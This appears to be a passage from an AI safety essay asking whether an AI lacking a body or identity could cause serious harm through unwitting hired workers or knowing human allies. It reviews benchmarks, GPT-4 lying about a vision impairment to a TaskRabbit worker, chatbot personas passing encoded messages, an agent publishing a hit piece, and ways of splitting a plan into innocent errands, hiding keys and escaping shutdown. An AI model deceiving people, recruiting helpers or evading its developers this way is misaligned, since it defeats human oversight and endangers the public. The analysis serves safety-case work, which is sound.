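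Access falls between the two. An employee may hold a door open for a delivery, or forward a document to someone who seems to be a colleague. An AI that needs to get in repeatedly, or to get around a rule that everyone in the building knows, probably needs an insider who understands at least part of what is happening.

Plan A therefore needs only unwitting workers, as long as the AI can find them and the account and the computers look like ordinary business. If either the account or the computers look too suspicious, the AI is limited to what it can do alone until it finds an ally.

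### Experiments with partial help

Several groups have compared AI agents working alone with agents that get some human help, mostly to build better assistants. The largest gains come when a person watches the agent and can take over.

Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) built CowPilot, a browser extension whose agent proposes each step and carries it out after five seconds unless the person objects. Three of the researchers played the human on 27 web tasks. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 48% of the tasks alone and 95% with a person, who took 15% of the steps. People working without the agent completed 89% and took about ten steps per task, compared with about one when they had the agent. They usually stepped in because the agent was repeating an action that didn't work or had made an obvious mistake, such as opening a list of customers to look for an order.

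With a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, success rose from 4% to 81%, but the person now took nearly half the steps, and the pair did worse than people working alone. The result is therefore better evidence of the people's own ability than of how much their help improved the AI.

*ProSoftArena* (2026) found a similar gain on tasks in VSCode, a code editor. On the harder tasks, an agent based on GPT-5 succeeded 27% of the time alone and 73% of the time when an expert could take over. The expert stepped in about three times per task, for a total of 48 seconds. The tasks are short, though. Across all the software at this level of difficulty, experts took an average of 83 seconds to do a whole task themselves.

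The researchers also tried letting the agent decide when to ask for help. It asked about once every three tasks, and its success rate rose only from 27% to 33%. The same expertise was available in both versions, so most of the gain from takeovers depended on a person noticing that something had gone wrong.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness directly in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could recover this information by asking a simulated human the right questions. With all the information supplied at the start, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to notice the gaps and ask, it solved 39%, the best result of the four models. On the programming tasks, no model reached 10%. They also trained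 a smaller model to ask better questions, which improved its results, so developers may be able to fix this weakness fairly easily.

For now, this weakness probably widens the gap between workers and allies. An ally who knows the plan can watch the AI and step in, as the people in the browser experiment did. An unwitting worker does only what the AI requests, so the AI has to recognise where it needs help, and these agents did that badly. This matters less in plan A, because a bank's refusal is hard to miss.

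Human advice tends to help an AI less than having a person take over. In *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents 322 simple jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Experienced freelancers marked the results against a checklist and explained what was wrong, but did none of the work themselves. The agents then tried again. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 40% to 51%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 20% to 32%, and GPT-5 from 20% to 34%. Some of the improvement may have come from having another attempt, and the freelancers who gave the feedback knew exactly how the work would be marked. The researchers work at Upwork, which has a commercial interest in showing that AI needs freelancers.

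*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested a Microsoft system on 162 questions that required web searches, files or code. The system answered 30% correctly alone and 52% with a simulated user who had a written plan for each question. It asked for help on only 10% of the questions, although the user also commented on its plans beforehand. But the user supplied the final answer on 18% of the questions, when the system had none, so some of the gain probably came from the user answering in its place. The simulated user was a language model, and a real person might be more perceptive or less patient.

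*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the widest comparison, tested five models on 397 tasks with and without a simulated human partner. The partner raised the success rate by 8 percentage points on average, but results varied widely by model and task. GPT-4.1 went from 13% to 67% on research tasks, with the partner taking either 7% or 20% of the steps (the paper gives both figures). Claude Sonnet 4 failed every research task in both conditions, largely because it submitted its work without consulting the partner much. On airline bookings, GPT-4.1 did worse with a partner. Some of the gains are also easier to get than they look, because the partner in the customer-service tasks held information that the agent needed.

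Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing overall from its partner. On programming tasks the partner took 41% of the steps, but the model's success rate stayed below 2%. The same model reached 81% in the browser experiment, where people could do steps for it. The tasks were different, but the contrast suggests that a weak AI gets little help from advice it can't use and much more from someone who will do steps for it.

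The timing of help also matters. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) tested an agent that had to craft objects in a game. The agent asked an expert for help after a set number of failures. Waiting for three failures instead of one cut the human share of the work from nearly 30% to 10% on the harder task. When the agent waited longer than that, its success rate fell sharply.

Evidence from everyday use of AI is more recent but harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a researcher four to eight hours. This shows that help was common, but not how many of those tasks would have failed without it. Anthropic compared requests sent by software with conversations in which users can correct the AI as it goes. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts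 in half*, the success rate for software requests fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours, while in conversations it would fall to 50% only at around 19 hours. Anthropic attributes the gap to users' corrections, but some of it may arise because people bring different tasks to conversations or break long tasks into manageable pieces.

### From web tasks to harmful plans

In almost all of these experiments the person, real or simulated, wanted the AI to succeed and knew what success would look like. For example, someone looking for an order can see that the agent has opened the wrong page. A worker who doesn't know the purpose of a job can't make that judgement, so the results are a poor guide to what unwitting workers would add. They are a better guide to what allies would add, although even an ally may not know what a plan should look like halfway through if nobody has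 carried it out before.

The people were also good at the tasks. In the browser experiment they could do 89% of them without any AI, so they could usually spot and fix an error. Very few people could do that in an attempt to make a pathogen or take over a company's network. A sympathetic helper with no training might be no better than the AI at the steps where the AI is weakest. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that people may approve what an agent recommends if it sounds confident. A helper like that will follow the AI's instructions without catching its mistakes.

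Mistakes in these experiments also did no lasting harm. Most of the tasks took minutes, and nobody was trying to stop the agent. A harmful plan could take months and run into banks, security staff and police, whose job is partly to notice when something looks wrong. An error might then end the plan before anyone could correct it. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) is the closest comparison. It found that occasional human guidance could get agents out of unproductive loops and past the limits of their tools, but the contests were legal and people could help openly.

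These differences mostly suggest that the experiments exaggerate how much help would add to a harmful plan. But the experiments could also understate it, because the tasks were on computers, where the agents already had the accounts and tools they needed and could often do a fair share of the work alone. In plan A, help matters so much because the AI has almost no chance of opening the account or installing the computers itself. None of these experiments measured what happens when an AI that is good at everything else gains the use of a body or a legal identity.

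## Can an AI get workers who do not know what they are working for?

An AI that lacks a body or a legal identity could try hiring people without telling them what the work is for. Businesses often hire people this way. A technician can install computers in a rented room without knowing what will run on them. It's less clear whether an AI can find such people, pay them, instruct them and check whether they did the job.

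### The TaskRabbit test

In the best-known example, from early 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, that it had a vision impairment. According to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, press reports presented this as an AI spontaneously hiring a human. The log in *The TaskRabbit example*, published by ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, shows that GPT-4 did less than those reports suggested.

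The researchers gave the model a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. They told it to hire someone to open an account with an online service, which the model couldn't do itself because signing up involved a CAPTCHA. A researcher operated the web browser, typing and clicking as the model directed, and was fairly forgiving when its commands were unclear.

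With all this in place, the model did quite well. It wrote a clear job description, offered $20, picked a worker and answered his question about which email address to use. He opened the account within about 15 minutes. When the model tried to log in, it encountered another CAPTCHA and decided to pass the problem to another copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. A researcher replaced that reasoning with a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

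The worker solved one puzzle. When a second appeared, he asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot. The model reasoned that it should hide that it was a robot and claimed to have a vision impairment, a lie nobody had suggested. The worker sent another answer, but the puzzle had expired by the time the model used it, plausibly because going through a person was slow. The researcher then ended the test.

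The test therefore showed that GPT-4 could handle a conversation with a hired worker, including an awkward question, but not that it could come up with the plan, get an account or find the money. ARC Evals allowed this much help because it wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond what the model could manage alone. It no longer helped stuck agents in the later evaluation by Kinniment and colleagues.

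The worker knew that he was opening an account and solving puzzles for a client who couldn't, but not that the client was an AI or that the job was part of a test of autonomous replication. When he became curious, one sentence was enough to keep him working. This was only one person doing a small job, and he might have asked more questions if the job had been stranger.

### A marketplace for AI clients

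GPT-4 tried to hide that it was an AI, but it wouldn't have needed to on RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 with the stated purpose of letting AI agents hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 task listings publicly visible on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the listings had attracted 50,953 applications. Ninety-nine of the listings (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which are built for software, rather than through the ordinary website.

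A job posted through a programmatic channel didn't necessarily come from an autonomous AI, because people can use these channels too. Some accounts were almost certainly automated, including one that posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart, but someone could do that with a simple script. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of people using the site for fraud, but only suggestive evidence of AI agents hiring workers in ways their owners hadn't approved. The share of jobs posted through programmatic channels could also understate how many came from AIs, since an AI that used the ordinary website would have looked like a person.

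There is even less evidence that the work got done. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no worker hired, and according to the paper, workers had filled 0.8% of all advertised places. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. The researchers suspect that clients often take work this way without paying. They may be right, but a listing would look the same if the client had lost interest and closed it.

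The number of willing workers is uncertain too. The figure of 539,000 registered workers comes from the site itself. The paper's breakdown of applications by channel adds up to 29,953, not 50,953. And 57% of the listings date from the launch week, when the site was a novelty. But even the lower figure is an average of almost 100 applications per listing, so it seems safe to conclude that many people will apply for odd jobs from a stranger who may be a machine. The study is much weaker evidence that AI agents were achieving anything through these workers.

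The study does show how little the workers could see of who was hiring them or why. The site labelled the client as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all those from programmatic channels. The descriptions gave the immediate task but not the reason for it. One automated system posted listings that asked people to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours, which someone might want for a directory or for a burglary. Another listing, apparently from an AI agent, asked someone to hand a man a cold Pepsi at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Both of the study's coders independently marked this listing as relevant to security. It gave a worker no way to check who wanted the man met at that door, or why, so the label is defensible even if it seems overcautious for delivering a drink.

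### Errands that add up to a crime

Joshua Krook explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* how a planner can keep workers ignorant of a plainly criminal plan by dividing it into parts and giving each to a different person. In one of his examples, the plan is a terrorist attack, and the errands include renting storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event. Each errand is legal and ordinary, so a worker who sees only one has no reason to refuse or report it.

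Criminal law calls such a worker an innocent agent, meaning someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime. Krook illustrates this with *Saunders and Archer*, a sixteenth-century English case. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, although his wife had handed over the apple. She was innocent because she didn't know about the poison.

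An inability argument can't assume that fear of prosecution will keep people from working for a criminal AI. Workers who don't suspect a crime have no such fear, and they are generally not guilty. The law can normally still deter the planner, since a person who uses unwitting workers to commit a crime is guilty of it. That deterrent is missing when the planner is an AI, because an AI can't be prosecuted, and its user and developer may not be guilty either if they didn't intend the crime.

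Krook notes that a worker who suspects a crime and decides not to ask may be liable through wilful ignorance. He also proposes holding workers strictly liable (without proof of intent) for risks that are common knowledge. Strict liability would probably make people ask more questions before accepting odd jobs, but it would do little about errands that carry no obvious risk.

The apple case also shows what a planner loses by keeping a helper ignorant. Saunders wanted to kill his wife, but she shared the poisoned apple with the child because she didn't know it was dangerous. An ally who knew the plan wouldn't have shared the apple.

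Dividing a plan also has a limit, because somebody has to put the parts together. If the parts are files or accounts, the AI can do this itself. If they are physical objects, the person who assembles them sees more of the plan than anyone else and is the most likely to work out what it is. Krook's example tends to hide this limit because it has a human user who wants the attack and could presumably do the assembly. An AI with its own aim and no ally would have to hire someone to do it.

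### Two AI managers

The best-documented cases of AI agents directing paid people in 2026 come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that lets agents run small businesses to see what they do. In April it opened a shop in the city, Andon Market, run by an agent called Luna, which uses Anthropic's Claude models. According to Moneywise, the company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna a $100,000 budget and access to a credit card. Luna advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants with its camera off, and hired people to staff the shop. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. Andon Labs staff still approve significant purchases.

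In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. By then it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) explains that people reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, with a budget of $21,000 and an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, secured permits for outdoor seating and set up accounts with wholesalers. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Mona gives the baristas instructions through Slack, an office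 messaging service.

Both businesses bring Andon Labs publicity, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. That is a reason to discount the more colourful stories. But the agents did recruit people and direct them for months, far more than GPT-4 managed with one worker in 2023.

Neither case involved deception about the aim, since the staff knew they were working in a shop or a café. As in the TaskRabbit test, people supplied the money and the accounts. In the two businesses, a company also signed the contracts and backed the agent if something went wrong. An AI that has escaped from its developer would have no such sponsor, and finding one might be harder than finding workers.

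An AI that a company already uses wouldn't have this problem. If its job includes ordering supplies or hiring contractors, it has a budget, a working account and its employer's reputation. A private user can be a sponsor too. Krook imagines someone who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has hired freelancers and built an illegal pyramid scheme. The user was the first unwitting helper, because he supplied the card or the login without knowing what the agent would do with it.

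### What limits the help

Money limits long jobs much more than short ones. At RentAHuman's median price, the $250 on GPT-4's debit card would have paid for ten errands, and Luna's budget would have paid for 4,000. Regular staff are harder to pay for. By May, Mona's café had taken $5,700 in sales and used up more than $16,000 of its budget. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in. This suggests that an AI that can hire people may not be able to afford to keep them, though cafés are a hard way to make money and an AI might be able to earn enough for wages some other way.

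Some tasks can't be made to look harmless, but fewer than one might hope. A RentAHuman listing for opening email accounts in bulk, which the coders classed as fraud, drew 87 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar also cite earlier research that found about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where the clients were human, involved this sort of abuse. Some people will evidently do work that looks slightly dishonest if the dishonesty is of a familiar kind. This doesn't show that they would do work that looks as if it might kill someone.

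Marketplaces could refuse many of the cruder jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after reading and labelling these ones. They also expect a careful client to evade the rules. Screening works best on tasks that a worker could have recognised as suspicious. When each errand looks innocent, a marketplace is better placed than a worker to notice a problem, because it can see everything a client has posted and each worker sees only one job.

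Current AI managers seem to be weakest at checking work. Checking is easy when the result is digital, as when GPT-4 checked its new account by trying to log in. But Luna had to manage people it couldn't see, and one of them told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he'd ever had, under "a damn near non-entity". Mona forgets old orders once they drop out of its working memory, and Andon Labs blames this for some of its stranger purchases. A developer who argued that an AI this forgetful can't run a criminal workforce would need to test each new model, because memory is an obvious thing for developers to improve.

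Workers can correct some of an AI's mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes an Andon Labs post about Mona, an AI that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. The baristas could correct Mona because they knew what a café is for. Workers who believe a cover story will correct mistakes based on the purpose they have been told. If an AI tells a technician that a room full of computers is for an animation studio, he may notice that the cooling is inadequate, which also helps the real plan. But he may also replace the machines with ones that are better for animation, which may not suit the real plan.

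Suspicion is the hardest limit to estimate. One of Luna's first employees told reporters that he had been wary because of AI scams, but he took the job. The TaskRabbit worker asked his question and carried on. Both workers worried about who the client was, and that worry will probably fade as people get used to working for AI agents. Suspicion would then have to come from the task itself, and a single errand reveals little about the plan. Someone who works for the same client for months sees more of it and has more chances to check what he is told against what he sees. An AI can replace a worker who quits, but he can still tell the police what he saw.

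### Which missing abilities no longer count

To rule out unwitting human help, a developer would have to show that people won't do the work, and the evidence suggests that they will when the work is ordinary. Pointing out that nobody has yet caught an AI running a group of unwitting freelancers isn't enough.

A safety case therefore can't rely on an AI's lack of a body when the missing step is an everyday errand, such as delivering a package, visiting an address, making a phone call or installing standard equipment. It also can't rely on the AI's inability to do small tasks that almost anyone can do, such as the CAPTCHAs in the TaskRabbit test. It can't rely on the AI's lack of a professional skill that firms routinely hire outsiders for, unless the job would alarm the professional. And it shouldn't assume that an AI can't recruit, since Luna and Mona both hired staff.

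Lacking money and a legal identity still limits an AI, but only if it has no access to anyone's accounts. That is plausible for an AI that has just escaped to an unfamiliar server, and much less plausible for one that buys things for a company. So in plan A, the software business that needed a bank account and a room of computers, it is easier to hire someone to handle the computers than the bank account.

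Clymer and colleagues suggested a proxy task in which the AI opens a Mechanical Turk account. A better task would give the AI a working account and a modest budget, and have it get hired testers who don't know the purpose to do a physical job. If the AI fails, the developer learns something about its ability to use people. Unwitting workers can't give help that depends on knowing the plan, so for that the AI would need someone who knows what it is doing and helps anyway.

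## Would anyone knowingly help, and what could they add?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems could recruit people who would knowingly help them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he imagines a huge number of AIs, each about as capable as a person working remotely, that try to overthrow humanity. People can switch off the servers they run on, so the AIs need property that is safe from shutdown. They could give human allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and acquire property for them. Because a person would officially own everything, the authorities might find it very hard to detect the danger.

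Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could win people over by manipulation, deception, threats, or sincere promises to treat their friends well once the AIs are in charge. A helper deceived about the purpose of the work is an unwitting worker. A blackmailed helper knows the purpose but will probably go to the police as soon as he thinks it is safe. Persuasion and promises seem more likely to produce a committed ally.

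Karnofsky calls the details speculative and doesn't estimate how many people would help. The AIs in his scenario could number hundreds of millions, so they could approach a great many people and would need only a few to agree. A single escaped AI would have far fewer chances to find help.

### Reasons to help

Besides reward, people might help an AI because they are attached to it, believe that it is conscious or that its makers mistreat it, think AI ought to succeed humanity, or are curious. Their motive probably affects how far they will go. Someone attached to a chatbot wants to keep it running and may not care about its other goals. Someone who thinks it is a prisoner might break rules to free it, but would often balk at hurting people. A paid accomplice may betray the AI for a better offer, and someone who helps out of curiosity can stop whenever he gets bored or frightened.

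An ideological ally would be more dependable because he agrees with the AI's aim. Karnofsky lists "Isn't it fine or maybe good if AIs defeat us?" as a common question, so some people at least entertain the idea. (He replies that the AIs' goals might have nothing to do with anything humans value.) But the best-documented cases of people acting for an AI mostly involve attachment, belief in its consciousness, curiosity or money.

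### From sympathy to action

Sympathy for an AI is easy to find. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, user protests led the company to restore it within days, though it retired the model in February 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzes 1,482 posts by 381 accounts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, for example as a friend, and 13% expressed practical dependence on it.

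Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked only part of its work, so the figures are rough. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 42% contained demands that OpenAI restore or maintain access to GPT-4o, and 46% contained demands that the company explain or take responsibility for its decisions. Only 3.5% contained requests for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, such as through published weights. Another 12% concerned rights and welfare, but that category combines the rights of AI with those of users.

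The campaign lasted for months, but it required little of participants and was almost entirely legal. Asking OpenAI to release the weights is very different from trying to steal them. There may have been exceptions, as TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's GPT-4o deprecation triggers user revolt* (2025) reports second-hand that OpenAI employees received threatening messages about the model.

Most campaigners seem to have wanted to keep the model they were used to for their own sake. But their attachment could protect an AI. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead those users to oppose its removal. This could happen even if the model had no aims.

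Other users worked on a chatbot's behalf. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) draws on a search of hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, for people who believed they had "awakened" a persona in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. These people posted the persona's manifestos, campaigned for AI rights, and shared prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some saved descriptions of a persona so that it could reappear later. Many forums removed these posts, but that hardly seemed to deter them.

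This is closer to helping an AI with its own aims, if the personas had any. Lopez thinks the behaviour most likely arose by accident and persisted because it happened to spread itself. One commenter suggested that the users might see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow minds. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity played a part, but thought the chatbots had also inflated the users' sense of their own importance. Helping mainly took time, and the activities she describes were mostly legal. Some personas wrote plans for replacing human civilisation, which she found very silly. She went looking for these accounts, so her post isn't evidence of how common they are.

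In one exchange that Lopez found, two personas switched to an encoding that people can't easily read. The users presumably kept passing the messages along without knowing what they contained. So a person can be devoted to an AI and still not know what he is helping it do.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who worked on LaMDA, a system for building chatbots, came to believe that it was sentient. According to Fox Business' *Google fires employee, a Christian mystic* (2022), Google put him on leave in June 2022 for talking to outsiders about LaMDA and fired him the following month. He had also published transcripts of his conversations with it. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports that Lemoine said LaMDA had asked him to find a lawyer. In an interview quoted in Scottish Legal News' *And finally… AI right*, he said he had invited a lawyer to his house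 to talk to LaMDA, and that the lawyer then "started filing things on LaMDA's behalf".

Lemoine was an insider who, by his own account, acted at an AI's request, and he lost his job after speaking publicly about it. But the help he gave was publicity and an introduction to a lawyer, which might suit an AI that wanted legal rights but would harm one that was trying to stay hidden.

In 2025, a man from upstate New York who goes by his middle name, James, became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. He told CNN, in a story carried by the local station KION, that he had tried to "free the digital God from its prison" by moving it to a computer in his basement. ChatGPT advised him on what to buy and where. The episode lasted nine weeks. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) puts the cost at $900 and says James hid the project from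 OpenAI because he feared the company would shut the chatbot down. He reports no history of psychosis.

James couldn't have succeeded, because he didn't have ChatGPT's weights and his computer almost certainly couldn't have run them. But he spent weeks and a fair amount of money trying to give an AI a place to run. He began to doubt the project when he read a newspaper article about Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT had convinced he had made a great mathematical discovery. Brooks had stopped believing this after Google's chatbot, Gemini, told him the claims were impossible. Allies who change their minds this easily aren't very committed, though a more capable AI might prepare them for what they would read or hear.

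The most serious case is still an allegation. O'Brien (2026), *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, describes a lawsuit against Google by the father of Jonathan Gavalas. According to the suit, Gavalas came to believe that Gemini was his conscious wife, trapped in a warehouse near Miami airport, and in late September 2025 he went to the area armed with knives to intercept a truck that never appeared. He killed himself a few days later. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports the family's claim that he was following Gemini's commands to "liberate" it. Google responded that Gemini is designed not to encourage violence, and that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. A press report copied on the website of the Minnesota House of Representatives adds that Gemini sometimes tried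 to end the conversation.

If the suit is accurate, Gavalas was prepared to commit a serious crime for what he took to be an AI's purposes. He and James were probably not allies in the strict sense, because the chatbots seem more likely to have been continuing a story than pursuing an aim. The plans were also hopeless, since ChatGPT couldn't move into a basement and no truck arrived, but both men were willing to act on them anyway. A future AI that could plan competently might get much more help from people like them.

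### Curiosity and money

Some people give an AI a lot of freedom without believing anything unusual about it. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected code it submitted to a software library he helps maintain. Shambaugh's account, which the AI Incident Database reprinted as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), includes a statement from the agent's anonymous operator, who called the project a social experiment. The operator had given the agent its own accounts and virtual machine, and switched between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything it was doing. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long.

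The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack appeared. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instructions or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. In the most likely case, the operator wasn't an ally, because the agent's assigned aim was to fix scientific software. But someone who leaves an agent running after it has harmed a stranger is helping it as an ally would. Curiosity was enough motive for this help, which probably required very little from the operator.

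Money can have a similar effect. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes people who set up agents with their own cryptocurrency wallets. The agents trade or sell services and spend their earnings on the computing power that keeps them running, while their owners take the surplus. On Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, agents issue digital tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents. Some hardware for such agents can hide their keys even from the people who set them up.

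These arrangements can be legal and continue as long as they are profitable. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a wallet doesn't make an agent independent, since the agent's operator may still be able to shut down the models or servers it relies on. The owner also chooses the agent's objective, so he isn't its ally. But an owner who cares only about income has little reason to examine how a profitable agent earns it, or to switch the agent off if its aims begin to change.

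### What an ally adds

A hired worker can carry a box or install a computer. An ally can also use judgement throughout the plan. He can remember why the AI made a decision, notice when circumstances have changed, and act without waiting for instructions, which would be especially useful to an AI with a memory as poor as Mona's. He can also repair errors at any step, which is what plan B needed.

An ally can also lend an escaped AI a legal identity for as long as it needs one, sponsoring it as Andon Labs sponsored its AI managers. Banks and landlords would then deal with an ordinary customer.

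An ally can also give an AI somewhere to run. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) observes that today's agents typically depend on a human operator for computing power and tools. A sympathiser with some technical knowledge could become that operator if he could afford it. A home computer may be enough for a small model, but the largest models need expensive hardware, so an ally with $900 is much less useful to them than one with a company.

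Inside access is harder to get but could be more useful to an AI. An employee may be able to get an AI past controls it can't defeat alone, and may know which rules colleagues actually enforce. Lemoine's case suggests that an employee can sympathise with a system even after working closely with it, but may go to the press instead of helping it quietly.

Far more people would probably help an AI than could help it well. One of the main things an AI needs an ally for is to notice when its plan makes no sense, and someone who is deluded about the AI may be unable to do that. James, for example, bought a computer that was no use for his purpose. Some people who sympathise with an AI or give it freedom are more capable. Lemoine was a professional engineer, and MJ Rathbun's operator evidently knew how to run an agent.

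An ally may also object to the AI's aim. Someone who wants to free an AI he believes is suffering might stop helping if he learned that it wanted to make a pathogen. The AI could hide that part of the plan, but he would then be only an unwitting helper in the part that mattered most.

### The risk of exposure

An ally who knows the plan can confess, boast, fall out with the AI or get caught, while an unwitting worker has little to reveal. If each ally has a 5% chance per year of exposing the plan, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* allies exposes it within a year is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 14% for three allies and 64% for twenty. Over five years, it rises to 54% for three and more than 99% for twenty. The 5% is invented, and the real figure would depend on the people and the plan. But unless the risk per person is tiny, a plan that needs many informed people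 is unlikely to stay secret for long.

A lone ally largely avoids this limit. At the same rate, the chance of exposure is 5% in one year and about 23% over five. He can also hire unwitting workers for jobs he can't do himself, without anyone else learning the plan. The limit matters more when a plan needs several specialists who would recognise what they were making, because the AI can't easily keep any of them ignorant.

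Real allies' risks of being caught wouldn't be independent. If they all used the same chat group, a single investigation might catch everyone. With the same 5% risk for each ally, this link makes it less likely that anyone is caught in a given year, but more damaging when someone is. An AI could limit the damage by dealing with each ally separately, though it would then have to coordinate them all itself.

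An AI that recruits people through its developer's own service also leaves records of the conversations that the developer could search, but these help only if someone checks them in time. The Gavalas family's lawyer told O'Brien it was unclear whether Google's systems had ever flagged the most alarming conversations to human reviewers. The developer may have no such records once an AI is running on an ally's server.

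The known cases can't show how often allies stay silent, because anyone who has helped an AI and told nobody is missing from them. Lemoine spoke to the press, James told his story after he had given up, and MJ Rathbun's operator came forward anonymously.

### How many people would help?

Michigan Public reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be about 560,000 of 800 million users. This figure isn't an estimate of potential allies, because most of these people will never try to free a chatbot, and it doesn't measure how many people might help an AI for money, out of curiosity or on principle.

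The GPT-4o campaign gives a rough idea of how many people act on sympathy when doing so is easy. The 6,270 accounts in Wu's study amount to about one for every 130,000 weekly ChatGPT users. That is surely an undercount of sympathisers, since many will have posted elsewhere or not at all. But posting is legal and takes a few minutes, and presumably far fewer people would do something expensive or criminal.

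If one in a hundred million people would knowingly help an AI do serious harm, there would be eight of them among 800 million users. This rate is invented too, and the true one could be much higher or close to zero. A popular chatbot would already be talking to all eight, although it would have to work out who they were. An escaped AI would have to find them first, and anyone it approached by mistake might report it.

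A large user base makes it plausible that an AI could find a few people willing to spend money or break rules for it. The evidence that people would knowingly help it cause serious harm is much weaker and consists mainly of one disputed lawsuit. None of these studies or reports measures how many such people there are, so it remains unclear whether a safety case should assume allies this rare. A survey might not establish the number either. James, for example, used ChatGPT much as he used Google until the spring of 2025, and would presumably have said no if asked then whether he would secretly help it escape.

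## Should a safety case assume the worst helper or the likely one?

Nobody knows how many people would knowingly help an AI do serious harm, but anyone who writes an inability argument has to make an assumption about this. A safety case that doesn't mention human allies in effect assumes there are none. A cautious developer could assume the AI will find a committed ally, since an inability claim ought to hold in the worst case. Or the developer could assume only the help the evidence makes likely, which for now means unwitting workers doing ordinary jobs.

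### The case for the worst helper

An inability claim is supposed to hold even if nothing restricts the AI. A developer that relies on restrictions has to show that they work, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. The absence of helpers looks a lot like a restriction. If an AI is harmless only because nobody will lend it a bank account, other people's behaviour is protecting the public, and the developer should present evidence about that behaviour.

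Safety cases already rest on pessimistic assumptions about motives. In an inability argument, developers assume that the AI tries to cause harm, and in their control arguments, Clymer and colleagues assume that some AIs and some users pursue the best harmful strategy available to them. It would be odd to assume malicious AIs and malicious users but rule out cooperation between them. One reply is that the assumptions serve different purposes. Testers assume that the AI is trying because otherwise they can't find out what it can do, whereas giving it a helper adds another person's abilities to its own. This explains why testers must assume effort and needn't always assume help, but it doesn't make help less likely.

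Another argument, made by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that one or two allies may be enough. They compare an AI on its owner's servers to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison, and think that a superintelligent AI might need only "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". If so, an estimate that allies are very rare gives little reassurance, because an AI that is harmless without allies could be catastrophic with two.

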